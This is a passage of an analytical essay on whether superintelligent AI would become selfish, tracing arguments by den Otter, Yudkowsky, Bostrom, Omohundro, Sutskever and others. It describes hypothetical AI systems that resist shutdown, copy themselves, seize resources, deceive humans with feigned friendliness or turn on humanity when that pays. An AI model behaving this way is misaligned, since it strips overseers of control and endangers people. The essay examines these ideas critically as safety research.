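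But den Otter thought that several new superintelligences would more likely settle for some kind of compromise than fight to the death. In March 2000 he argued that mutually assured destruction, which kept the nuclear powers from attacking one another, had worked even for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", so it ought to work for highly rational Powers.

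## What a mind that did not evolve would lack

Den Otter expected a superintelligence to do without altruism, bonding and honour because those traits were products of human evolution. But natural selection also gave humans selfishness, vengefulness and the wish to dominate. If a designed mind lacks every trait that evolution gave humans, it lacks these too, and den Otter needs another reason to expect hostility.

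In an email exchange of September 2000, Michael Lorrey objected that a superintelligence developed by humans would itself be a product of millions of years of evolution. Yudkowsky replied that it would be the product of creatures that evolution had shaped, and that nobody could conclude from this that it would behave like them. Pocket calculators, for example, were also designed by evolved creatures, but they don't feel hunger. Lorrey also expected an AI to help its creators in order to earn more autonomy. Yudkowsky answered that Lorrey had not explained where a desire for independence would come from.

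Yudkowsky (2001) developed this argument at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He now wanted programmers to give an AI the final goal of being "Friendly", meaning that it would benefit humans and not harm them. He thought people misjudge how hard this is because they picture the AI as a human. Their instincts for understanding other minds evolved when humans were the only intelligent beings around, so they apply them to any mind.

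### Revenge

Yudkowsky asks what would happen if somebody punched an AI in the nose. A human's adrenaline rises and their hands form fists before they think. An AI without such a reflex has to work out a response from what it knows. If it knows nothing about people, it might conclude only that it should avoid that spot. If it understands that the person meant to hit it, it will realize that the fist would follow it to a new spot. It could then try to block the fist, change the person's decision, or remove the motive behind it, as when Yudkowsky imagines it politely asking the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

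Retaliating is a much less obvious strategy, because hurting a human does not in itself advance the AI's goals. The AI would have to understand that people attack less often when they expect retaliation. Even an AI that understood tit-for-tat might decide against it, since onlookers who would excuse a person for hitting back might want to destroy a machine that did the same.

An AI might not recognize an attack on itself. Yudkowsky describes an AI that needs 512 gigabytes of memory to control a city's traffic well. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can see that this will make its traffic model worse, but it has no particular reason to think that the vandal was targeting it rather than the memory or the traffic. Humans jump to that conclusion because so many of their concepts and emotions are organized around persons.

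Yudkowsky had often heard the objection that an AI would turn retaliation into an instinct once it saw that retaliation was useful, because an instinct is faster. He replied that humans have the instinct for reasons that don't apply to computers. Genes can't store a chain of reasoning, and neurons fire about 200 times a second, which is too slow for a person to think things through in a fight. A processor that takes two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning each time with almost no delay. He guessed that a reflex would cut the time needed by between 0.01% and 1%. But it would sometimes make the AI hit back when doing so damaged its own goals, so the AI would do better to keep retaliation as an instrumental goal and drop it whenever it didn't help.

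The percentages are guesses, but the argument requires only that the saving be small and the possible loss large. It applies to an AI that is choosing whether to give itself an instinct, but an AI could also acquire one without choosing it, if its makers bred or trained it in conditions that rewarded retaliation. Yudkowsky considered breeding and argued that people could select AIs by testing each one separately on problems. He argued that selfishness wouldn't help an AI on such a test if it was already trying its best for the sake of being Friendly. This is reasonable for isolated tests, but it doesn't rule out selfishness in AIs that compete with each other for money or customers.

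### Selfishness

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" to mean having any set of goals centred on oneself, which is broader than callousness. He wrote that humans have similar goals, but that each person's goals contain the word "I", which refers to someone different in each case. Natural selection produced goals of this kind because it acted mainly on individuals.

An AI will need some concept of itself, since it has to keep track of its own memory and improve its own code. Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't make it care about itself. Many of his plans depended on his computer, but he didn't regard its welfare as a goal in itself. A Friendly AI would think of its own parts the same way. If asked about its own welfare, a young AI would reply, "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question but still not find it persuasive.

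He also considered whether self-concern might arise automatically in any mind that can represent itself. If it did, he argued, the goal system would be the part that came to value itself. But humans value the whole person, body included, which is the unit that reproduces. This is decent evidence that human selfishness came from selection rather than self-awareness, although it doesn't rule out another kind of mind coming to value itself in some other way.

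Selection also made people's beliefs self-serving. Yudkowsky illustrates this with four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe:

- One admits that he wants the perks, so nobody has a reason to support him.
- One wants to serve the tribe and accurately says that she would do about as well as anyone else, which is not much of a campaign promise.
- One wants the perks and lies that she would do better than the others, but people are good at detecting lies.
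- One wants to serve the tribe and honestly overestimates how well he would do it.

The candidate who sincerely overrates their own merits wins, so selection favours such people. An AI that did not evolve this way would not tend to bias its beliefs in its own favour. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be as likely to bias them in favour of a tadpole in some puddle, but he immediately added that a malfunction is more likely to affect something inside the AI than something in a pond.

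In 1999 den Otter said that he would deliberately make an AI selfish by making survival its prime directive. Yudkowsky argued that the result would not resemble a selfish person. Other instincts limit human selfishness, partly because becoming a threat to one's society was often a bad strategy even for our ancestors. He compared the selfishness of a mind with self-preservation as its only final goal to that of a bacterium, because such a mind would have none of these limits.

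Selfishness needs a cause, and so does concern for others. Yudkowsky accepted the second point more clearly than he had in 1999, when he called altruism the default state of intelligence. He now wrote that "an AI isn't selfish or altruistic; an AI is an AI", meaning it would care about whatever its goals were about. He wanted to build on this blank state because he thought it much easier to give an AI concern for humans if there was no selfishness to suppress.

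### Pleasure and pain

Den Otter had also claimed that everybody is ultimately a hedonist. The version Yudkowsky heard most often was that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure and minimize its own pain, because that is the only rational thing to do.

Yudkowsky replied that pain serves to discourage whatever behaviour led to an injury and to draw attention to the damage. An AI could do both by reasoning. Suppose it wants to cross a room, gets distracted, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe. It can conclude that the distraction delayed it and give less weight to whatever process distracted it. It can also conclude that walking on the broken toe would make it worse at crossing rooms, and get the toe repaired. It needs a goal to do this, but it doesn't have to feel anything. Animals have automatic pain because they had to learn from their mistakes long before any could reason.

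In a subtler version of the argument, any mind must have an internal signal of success, and this signal is what the mind really wants. A clever enough AI would then take control of the signal and set it as high as possible, much as a person might wire an electrode into their brain's pleasure centre. Yudkowsky thought this confused a goal with its measurement. If every mind came to want its indicator of success, he asked, why wouldn't it then want an indicator of the indicator? He argued that an AI chooses between futures by how well they satisfy its current goals. If it wants to help people and foresees a future in which it does nothing but raise an internal counter, it will see that future as a breakdown and try to avoid it.

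This argument is convincing for an AI whose goals really are about the outside world. It doesn't show that people will succeed in building one, and Yudkowsky listed the runaway counter as one way an attempt at Friendliness could fail.

### The wish to dominate

Eighteen years later, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same symmetry in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) to argue that people had little to fear, because an AI would not want to take over the world. Zador is at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook.

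Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our history. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and so to reproduce. But intelligence doesn't create the drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They suggested that if humans had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation, since female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies. Male elephants often fight for dominance. Competing male orangutans sometimes fight too, but females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that the drive is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

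AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they never needed to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun were much more worried about weapons, unemployment and inequality, and thought that even in the worst case humans would still command the robots.

The animal comparisons support the claim that intelligence and the love of power are separate. The conclusion about takeover needs more support, because an AI might have reasons to gain power even if it didn't love power.

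### Harm without malice

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) had already described such reasons. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds so harmless. He argued that unless people design it very carefully, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The reasoning goes like this:

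1. The robot's final goal is to play good chess. Nobody has given it any wish to survive, to be rich or to control people.
2. It will play no chess while it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
3. It would play better with more computing power, chess books and a tutor, and it could get all of these with money. It therefore has a reason to acquire money.
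4. Its goal gives no weight to anything except chess. If robbing people at cash machines is the easiest way to get money, the robot has no reason not to do it.
5. The same steps work for almost any other goal that takes time and resources to achieve.

Suppose the robot expects to play another 1,000 good games, but there is a 1% chance that someone will permanently unplug it tonight. That risk lowers the average by ten games, so even without any fear of death, the robot has reason to give up as many as nine games to remove it.

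Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument about the off switch, while some adults at his lectures had screamed at him. He had expected people to start discussing how to design safe systems.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, suggests that an agent that can copy itself would spread copies over a wide area so that losing any one mattered less. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

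Bostrom (2012) gave the argument a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will*, calling it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes self-preservation, better technology, greater intelligence and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent must struggle to resist. He observed that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

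Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal would nearly always have some use for extra resources, so it might not stop once it had enough. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then spend the rest of time checking that there really were 32. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about. With advanced technology, expansion might also take very few of the AI's resources. It could build one spacecraft that copies itself, and the copies could settle much of the observable universe.

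Bostrom qualified his thesis. The reason for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future. An agent without easy ways of gathering resources may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and one with equally powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. He wrote that nobody yet fully understood how a superintelligence should act if it was unsure whether others existed. Such agents may also have other reasons that outweigh the ones the thesis describes.

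Zador and LeCun's article doesn't answer this argument. They showed that an AI would have no survival *instinct*, but Omohundro's robot doesn't have one either. Their remaining point is that people choose the goals and can include a rule against harming humans. That is fair, since Omohundro said only that the dangerous behaviour would appear if designers did nothing to prevent it. But the designers then have to think of everything that matters. Yudkowsky had described a traffic controller that runs over pedestrians to keep the cars moving faster. It isn't hostile to pedestrians, but nobody told it that running them over was bad.

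Den Otter can therefore keep much of his conclusion without claiming that selfishness is rational. A superintelligence might protect itself, seek control of resources and regard humans as a threat in order to calculate more digits of pi. This differs from the selfishness he had in mind, because an AI that cared only about pi would let itself be destroyed if that led to more digits. An AI whose final goal was human welfare would have similar reasons to protect itself and gather resources, but it would use those resources to help people.

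Cooperation can also be an instrumental goal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that any intelligent agent would learn to form alliances with its approximate equals, even if all it wanted was to build a 200-foot cheesecake. But humans also stay loyal to friends who are no longer useful to them. Yudkowsky thought that evolution favoured this because a friend who seems useless may turn out to be useful later, and because people prefer friends who won't desert them. Programmers would have to add this kind of loyalty on purpose. Similarly, Bostrom argued that his pi calculator might behave well while that helped it, but would change its behaviour at once if it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

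### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom combined this argument with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from drawing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, where you can't infer an agent's position on one from its position on the other.

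He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an AI that knew everything about morality would still need some desire to be moral. But Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume. Even if some moral truths do motivate anyone who fully understands them, a very intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

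Bostrom argues that a mind like this could be powerful even if it were irrational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his suffering to happen on Tuesdays, and that an agent's power comes from this sort of brilliance.

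The argument counts against both Yudkowsky's old hope that superintelligences would all find the same truth and act on it, and den Otter's belief that reason leads to selfishness. But it is a claim about what is possible, so someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect most intelligent machines to care about others, if becoming intelligent tended to produce sympathy. Bostrom said that some combinations of intelligence and goals might be much harder to build than others, and he thought that an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values. He made that judgement in 2012, before language models that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

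### Whether sympathy comes with intelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies should aim to build an AI that cares about sentient life. He said this might be easier than building one that cares about human life alone, because the AI would be sentient too. He pointed to mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same, and to the empathy humans feel for other animals. He thought this empathy emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he considered the most efficient way.

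*We are nowhere near AGI*, a commentary on the interview, treats this as a prediction that AI will care about sentient beings as it becomes more intelligent. Sutskever's claim was weaker. He told Patel that getting the first powerful systems to care about sentient life still "needs to be achieved", and he presented the idea as something companies should have on a short list.

Yudkowsky had argued against the underlying idea in *Sympathetic Minds*, a January 2009 essay in which he distinguished empathy from sympathy, which people often confuse. He defined empathy as predicting others by putting one's own brain into a similar state, and sympathy as being pleased when they are pleased and hurt when they are hurt. He agreed that humans predict each other by empathy, since the brain is too complicated for anyone to work out another person's behaviour from scratch. Evolution then added sympathy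 because the mirroring machinery was already there, and because a person who winces when a friend winces will help in many situations without needing a separate instinct for each. Sympathy was useful first with relatives and then with allies.

An AI need not take either step. It can move its computing resources from one task to another, so it could build a separate model of a person, perhaps using quite different methods from its own mind's, and keep the results apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky wrote, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." He imagined an AI that wants only paperclips but isn't yet strong enough to ignore humans. It would learn how they react and do whatever makes them favourable to it. It might display a smile when it made a paperclip, if that helped. He suggested imagining how such a mind sees people by picturing oneself as a machine with levers,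 some of which produce coins and some of which fire bullets.

The disagreement is partly about efficiency. If reusing one's own circuits is the most efficient way to understand other minds, as Sutskever believes, a system that learns under pressure to be efficient might well do it. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that runs like an ordinary computer program and can keep its models of other minds separate. Researchers could find out which of them is right about a given system by examining it.

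Using the same circuits to model itself and others would not be enough to give a mind sympathy, since humans do this and can still be cruel. Yudkowsky thought that people feel sympathy by default but switch it off for their enemies, and Sutskever conceded that our empathy for animals might not be big enough. A mind must also be able to have a feeling before it can share it. An AI that dealt with a broken toe by reasoning, without pain, would feel no pain when it modelled an injured person.

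Reusing one's own circuits ought to work best on minds that resemble one's own, and the minds most like an AI would be other AIs. This strengthens Patel's objection that there could eventually be trillions of AIs, so humans would be a very small fraction of all sentient beings, and an AI that cared about sentient life in general might not do much for us. Sutskever agreed that his criterion might not be the best one. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it, and that people might not like what a sufficiently powerful system did if it cared for sentient life in a very single-minded way.

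### Building in concern for people

If neither intelligence nor instrumental reasons reliably produce concern for people, designers would have to supply it. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI companies should give their systems "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton did not think that people could simply stay in control. According to Fox Business, he compared them to three-year-olds in a playground who employ an adult, and said the adult would easily find a way around them. Fortune reported that the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

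In *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data*, Palmer called this far stranger than Hinton's warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. But kin selection can favour care by a parent who needs nothing from the child, which makes the idea less strange. Maternal care is therefore a better model than friendship between equals for a superintelligence that has no use for humans.

However, a baby has only limited control over its mother, since it can make her get up in the night but has no say in where the family lives. If an AI treated adults as a good mother treats a baby, they would be safe but would decide very little. Maternal care is also selective. Herring gulls soon drive strange chicks away, and human parents usually put their own children first. Designers would have to copy the care, leave out the favouritism, and find some cue that made the AI respond to eight billion adults as a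 parent responds to an infant. Yudkowsky's warning about selfishness applies to maternal care too, because many other instincts limit it in humans.

Nobody knows how to copy human social desires into an AI, because nobody understands how evolution produced them. Sutskever described this puzzle to Patel. Genes could make people like the smell of food by connecting the sensors for certain chemicals to the brain's reward system. But people also care about how others see them, and the body has no sensor for that. The brain has to combine a great deal of information to work out where a person stands with others, and genes somehow make the person care about the result.

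Sutskever guessed that genes might create social desires by making people care about whatever activity occurs at a specific location in the brain, since brain regions are in roughly the same place in everyone. He then rejected this idea because some people lose half of their brain in childhood, and all the usual regions end up in the remaining half. If the genes relied on fixed locations, these people should lose some of their social desires, yet people with all kinds of unusual brains still care about their standing with others.

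The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has been trying to solve this puzzle. He thinks the cortex learns nearly everything it knows during life, while older parts of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate rewards. The older parts can't understand a friendship, but they may respond to crude signs of other people, such as faces and voices, which could help them detect when the cortex is thinking about people. If he is right, engineers could give a machine something like human social instincts by copying the innate reward circuits, and probably some of the experiences through which children learn about others, without copying a whole brain. His account is still a hypothesis, and nobody knows whether the same circuits would produce the same motives in a machine with no body or childhood. Engineers would also have to choose which instincts to include, since Trivers listed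 suspicion and moralistic anger as well as sympathy.

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing wants to avoid copying instincts altogether. He proposes to take an AI at about the human level, before it improves itself, and give it the final goal of loving humanity. As it became more intelligent, it would learn more about what love is and act accordingly. He hopes this would prevent what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its goal as stated but not as intended. An AI with the goal of maximizing happiness, for instance, might implant electrodes in everyone's brains and leave them in a permanent stupor.

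Psychologists distinguish romantic love, attachment to a particular individual, the companionate love of friends and family, and compassionate love for people in need. Prinzing wants an AI to have only companionate and compassionate love, so it would lack the attachment to a particular individual that one would expect in a mother. He draws on studies in which people consistently described love in terms of trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. In one of them, by Hegi and Bergner, people found it very contradictory to say that someone loved another person without being invested in that person's well-being for its own sake. Love therefore includes psychological altruism, as this report uses the term.

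The AI would love everyone equally, and this is meant to determine how it acts when people want to hurt each other. If Abe wants to see Bea destitute, someone who loves them both has no reason to help him. If Abe and Bea both insist that this person take sides, Prinzing suspects the most loving response would be to withdraw from both and hope they make up. He leaves open who should count as a person. Including fetuses and animals might lead the AI to prevent abortions and meat eating, so he suggests it might be best to let the AI find out what a person is.

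Prinzing compares his proposal with two others. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI should do what humans would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Prinzing objects that working this out for eight billion people would take an unimaginable amount of computation, that they might not agree on much even then, and that an AI would have no examples of such idealized wishes to learn from. Bostrom suggested that an AI should discover what is morally right and do it. Prinzing thinks this would give the best results if it worked. But he thinks humans disagree so much about morality that an AI would struggle to learn the concept from them, whereas it could observe many real examples of love.

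But those examples are of people who love only a few others. Prinzing himself says that humans don't love everyone, and certainly not equally. An AI would have no examples of equal love for eight billion people, just as it would have none of idealized wishes.

Prinzing also assumes that someone has solved the problem of expressing a concept like love in a form that a machine can use as a goal. The psychological studies don't help with this, because they are about how people use the word. They show that if an AI really loved us, it would care about our welfare for its own sake. But an AI could learn everything in those studies, and predict exactly what a loving person would do, even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

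## What reflection would do to inherited motives

Suppose that a superintelligence does start out caring about people, because its designers managed to build that in or because somebody uploaded a kind person. Den Otter did not expect the concern to last, since such a mind could edit its own motives. In 1999 he and his two main opponents on this point predicted quite different uses for that ability:

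- **Den Otter:** the mind deletes its altruism and keeps its selfishness.
- **Bostrom:** it keeps whatever final goals it already has.
- **Yudkowsky:** it discards its selfishness and does what is right.

Yudkowsky objected to selfishness, and on 1 August 1999 he also criticized what he called "selfness", meaning any attachment to the priorities one happened to start with.

### Deciding whether to stop caring

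Suppose an agent values another party's resources half as much as its own. It can decide how much each of them gets, and it can rewrite its values first. If it keeps its values, it will share, and both will end up with 8. If it deletes its concern for the other party, it will share nothing and end up with 10, while the other gets 0.

| | Agent's resources | Other's resources | Worth by the agent's present values | Worth by its own resources alone |
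|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its concern | 8 | 8 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 |
| Deletes its concern | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 |

The agent has to decide before it edits anything, so it decides by its present values. Deletion would lower the outcome from 12 to 10 by those values, so the agent refuses.

Deletion scores highest only in the last column, which gives the other party's 8 no weight. An agent would use that measure only if it had already stopped caring about the other party. Den Otter's prediction therefore assumes the selfishness it is supposed to prove.

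A proponent of the argument could reply that the agent should consider how it will feel afterwards, when it will no longer miss its concern for others. But if future satisfaction were the measure, the agent could do far better than become selfish. It could edit itself to get immense satisfaction from picking up a grain of sand, and then pick one up.

Deleting the concern would be pointless even if the agent cared much less about the other party. If it valued the other party's resources at a tenth of its own, sharing would be worth only 8.8 to it, so it would take the 10 without editing anything. The two options are equal when it values the other party's resources at a quarter of its own. An agent that keeps its concern can still act selfishly whenever that is better on balance by its present values, so deletion could only add selfish choices that are worse by those values.

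Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) makes the same point about friendship. A true friend cares about you and wants to keep caring, so someone who tries to make himself want to hurt you is not your friend. More generally, if your top goal is X and you think that wanting Y instead would make X less likely, you have no reason to make yourself want Y.

The best-known example comes from *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he will probably refuse a pill that he knows will make him want to kill. Telling him that he won't mind the killing once he has taken the pill would not help, because that is what he is afraid of.

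Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that most utility functions, the rules by which an agent scores outcomes, should be stable when the agent reflects on them, whether its goals are good or bad. A committed murderer would refuse a pill that turned him into Gandhi, and a selfish superintelligence would have no more reason to become altruistic than an altruistic one would to become selfish. They also pointed out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

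They added the condition that the AI must correctly predict how each change will affect it. An AI that wants to stay altruistic therefore has to program very carefully, because it might rewrite itself a million times. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. At one in a billion per change, it would be about 0.1%.

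### When an agent would change its goals

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom called the preservation of final goals "goal-content integrity" and listed it among the instrumental goals that most intelligent agents would share. He thought it was more fundamental than survival for software agents, because an agent that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy as long as something with the same goals carries on. Such an agent would sacrifice its own survival to preserve its goals, whereas den Otter had put survival first.

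Bostrom also described four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- **Signalling:** Others may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. It could then adopt the honouring of its commitments as a final goal and let them check that it had done so.
- **Other people's preferences:** Others may care what goals the agent has, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
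- **Preferences about its own goals:** It may already want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion, for example.
- **Storage:** Part of its goals may take up more memory or processing than it is worth.

Den Otter expected a superintelligence to shed honour, among other traits, but the first situation would give an agent a reason to acquire it. The more the agent needs others to trust it, the stronger that reason is.

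The fourth situation comes closest to his idea of a vestigial trait. In the example above, keeping the concern gains the agent 2 whenever the choice about sharing comes up. If the chance of that ever happening were only 1%, the concern would be worth 0.02 on average, and the agent would do better to delete it if storing it used up more than that. A mind alone in an empty universe might drop its concern for others for this reason. But while people exist, almost everything a superintelligence does with its resources affects them, so the choice would come up constantly. Den Otter's planet-sized computer also seems unlikely to be short of space.

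Humans, too, sometimes choose to change their values. Bostrom's example is a person who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. This person may want to experience being a parent, or to become someone who cares in that way. In either case, they acquire a new value because of one they already have.

### Minds with no clear final goal

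The best argument for den Otter's view is that evolved minds don't resemble the agent in the example. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom himself wrote that humans have competing drives, desires, plans and ideals that vary with their state. A person's top goal is often unclear and may not exist, so the argument for keeping it need not apply to us. Bostrom saw this as a good reason to build superintelligences with an explicit top goal. But den Otter wanted to become a superintelligence by uploading, and an upload would start with a human's competing drives.

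A mind that can edit its own motives could change in ways that most of those motives oppose. An uploaded human mind might be generous nearly all the time but bitter for a few hours after a betrayal. In an ordinary person, the bitterness passes and the generosity returns, but an upload with editing tools could delete its generosity during those few hours and be left with no motive to restore it.

Calm reflection might not settle the matter either. On 1 March 1999 Bostrom wrote that people who find a conflict between their fundamental values have to replace them with whichever weighted sum they prefer. Yudkowsky asked the next day why this wouldn't happen to one of Bostrom's AIs. It is a good question, because the weights can change what an agent does. The agent in the example shares if it values the other party's resources half as much as its own, but not if it values them a fifth as much.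 If a person's motives don't determine which weight is right, an upload of that person could think carefully about what it wanted and still settle on either one.

Even a mind with one clear goal can drift from it in small steps. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might well accept, since he would still be extremely unlikely to kill anyone and could save lives with the money. But he would be slightly less peaceful when he considered a second pill, and less peaceful still when he considered a third. Alexander suggests that Gandhi should choose a stopping point in advance and arrange to lose something valuable if he goes past it. An AI could also bind itself this way, if it saw the danger before making the first change to its motives.

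Den Otter is also right about altruism that is only a means to something else, since Bostrom's argument applies only to final goals. For example, if people help others only because watching them suffer is unpleasant, editing out the unpleasantness would be much easier than helping.

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested whether people help for this reason. They had 44 students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and asked the students whether they would take her place. Some could leave after two rounds, while others would have to watch all ten. The researchers also told some students that the woman was a lot like them, to make them feel more empathy. Among students who thought she was unlike them, 64% offered to take her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did if they could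 leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82% offered if they had to stay and 91% if they could leave.

Deleting one's sympathy would be the easiest escape. The results suggest that some people would take it, but that others want the victim to be all right and would see no point in deleting their sympathy. The experiment was small, and psychologists have argued since about whether the second group had a subtler selfish motive.

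None of this shows that an unstable mind would drift towards selfishness in particular. An upload could just as easily delete its selfishness on a generous impulse. Yudkowsky is a human example. On 1 August 1999 he told den Otter that he had started with ordinary human motives, but that his system of logical justification had eventually taken over and "blew away the scaffolding", until he no longer cared about his own survival. Selection could favour selfish minds if many were competing for resources, but den Otter's prediction was about what one mind would do when it examined its own motives.

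Den Otter also needed his own motives to survive the process, since he wanted to enjoy being a superintelligence. On 14 September 1999 Yudkowsky pointed out that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motivations, selfish or otherwise, people could use the same method to create a reliably benevolent Power.

### Evolutionary debunking

Den Otter and Yudkowsky both thought that a motive loses its authority once we know that it came from evolution. Den Otter applied this to altruism and Yudkowsky to selfishness. Philosophers call arguments of this kind evolutionary debunking arguments. They are meant to undermine a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true.

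The philosopher Sharon Street gave the most influential version in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. She began by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. We tend to think that we should stay alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should help people who have helped us. Creatures who thought this way would have left more descendants than creatures who thought the opposite.

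Street then asked how this influence is related to the independent truths about value, and argued that a realist can give only two kinds of answer:

1. **There is no relation.** In that case selection has been pushing our values around without regard to the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had ended up in the right place. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
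2. **Selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths.** This is a scientific claim, and she thought there was a better one. Parents who believe that they should look after their children will look after them, and this spreads their genes whether the belief is true or false. The truth of the belief adds nothing to the explanation.

Street concluded that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what living creatures value. This does not help den Otter, because on her view there was never an independent standard for altruism to fall short of, so discovering that altruism evolved would not show that anything is wrong with it. If the argument did discredit altruism, it would discredit the belief that one should stay alive in the same way.

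Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012) that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for selfishness but not the case for one kind of altruism.

They started from a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not solve. Sidgwick thought that careful reflection supports universal benevolence, the principle that each person should give anyone else's good as much weight as their own. But putting one's own good first also seemed rational to him. He could not show that either principle was mistaken, so reason appeared to support two conflicting principles.

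De Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed testing such principles by asking whether people find them self-evident after careful reflection, whether other careful thinkers independently agree, and whether the conviction lacks a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with its truth. Egoism fails the last test because selection would favor creatures that feel their own interests come first. Special concern for relatives and friends also fails, because Hamilton and Trivers explained how selection would produce such concern. But selection doesn't seem to explain why thoughtful people in many traditions have found universal benevolence compelling, since a creature that cared as much about distant strangers as about itself would leave fewer descendants.

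One argument is that reason might let humans recognize moral truths that evolution gave them no inclination to accept. Humans evolved the ability to reason because it was useful, but the same ability lets them do advanced physics and mathematics, which never helped their ancestors to reproduce.

This argument is close to Yudkowsky's 1999 claim that altruism is the default state of intelligence, but it is better because it is about the good of others. It still faces several difficulties.

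Guy Kahane, in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), objected that the evolutionary argument against egoism would also undermine universal benevolence. Universal benevolence tells people to promote everyone's good, but not what is good. Most people would start with the idea that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that belief at least as easily as it explains egoism. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, we have to give up the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves benevolence with very little to promote. If we can keep that belief despite its origin, an egoist can defend self-interest in the same way.

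Undermining the support for egoism also doesn't add any support for benevolence. Someone who had thought the two principles equally well supported could accept the whole debunking argument and still doubt both. De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on benevolence being self-evident to those who think about it carefully, but so far everyone who has done so belongs to one social species. If an unevolved superintelligence reached the same conclusion independently, that would be much better evidence, but we can't get it before such a system exists.

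### The expanding circle

Thirty years earlier, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer had described how reason might lead to benevolence. He accepted the biologists' view that human altruism began with relatives and cooperation partners. But humans also live in groups that expect people to justify what they do. Someone who takes more than their share can't defend this by saying "because I want it", since everyone else could say the same. They have to give a reason that others could accept, such as having done more of the work.

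Singer argued that once people reason like this, it is hard to find a good place to stop, and he compared reason to an escalator that can take people much further than they meant to go. If my interests don't matter more than my neighbour's just because they are mine, then my tribe's interests don't matter more than another tribe's just because it is mine. The same reasoning extends to other nations and races, and in Singer's view to every animal that can suffer.

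The growth of moral concern for foreigners, slaves and animals fits this account, though trade, travel and political struggle also contributed a lot. The account is hard to apply to a superintelligence because its first step depends on people having to justify themselves to neighbours who can punish or exclude them. Den Otter's superintelligence would have no such neighbours, so it might never take that step. A mind that learned to reason by arguing with people, or from a record of their arguments, might already have taken it.

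### A superintelligence that has to learn its goals

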